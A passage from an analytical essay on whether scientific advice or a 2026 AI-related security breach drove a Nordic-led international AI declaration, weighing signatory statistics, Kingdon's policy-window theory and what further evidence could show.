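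| | Signed | UN members in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a panel member | 10 | 37 | 27% |
| Countries without one | 10 | 156 | 6% |

The difference is large but is weak evidence of influence, because countries with strong AI research are more likely both to have a scientist on the panel and to care about AI policy. Norway helped to launch the declaration but has no panel member. All nine of the absent countries that the press named have at least one member.

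The September brief is very unlikely to have prompted the declaration, since both came out on the same day, but its authors may have spoken to officials earlier, and the July report was already available. Most of the declaration's requests also resemble older ones. The idea of bringing states together when AI passes a capability threshold combines the emergency agreements proposed at the scientists' dialogue in Venice with the cyber thresholds proposed at the one in London. The resemblance makes scientific influence plausible, but the drafters could have taken the same ideas from the IAEA or from the companies' safety policies.

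The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policies often change when a crisis makes politicians look for a solution and experts already have one prepared. The events of 2026 fit this pattern fairly well. The breach probably prompted leaders to act in September, and much of what they asked for probably came from years of scientific work. Scientists also helped governments see the breach as a warning about AI agents in general, when officials might otherwise have treated it as one company's security failure.

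Better evidence may emerge. A draft of the declaration from before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the breach, would show that the breach did not start the initiative. The Finnish and Norwegian officials who wrote the declaration could say in interviews whose papers they used and whom they consulted. Historians waited decades for the Soviet records on missile defence, but Nordic governments are more open, and researchers could ask for drafts now.

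The meetings of 2027 will provide further evidence of whether scientific advice or AI incidents do more to make governments act. Advice would seem more influential if governments used the second Global Dialogue or the G20 to adopt a common incident form or a capability threshold from the scientists' work without a fresh crisis. Action only in the weeks after another breach would suggest that incidents are the stronger cause.
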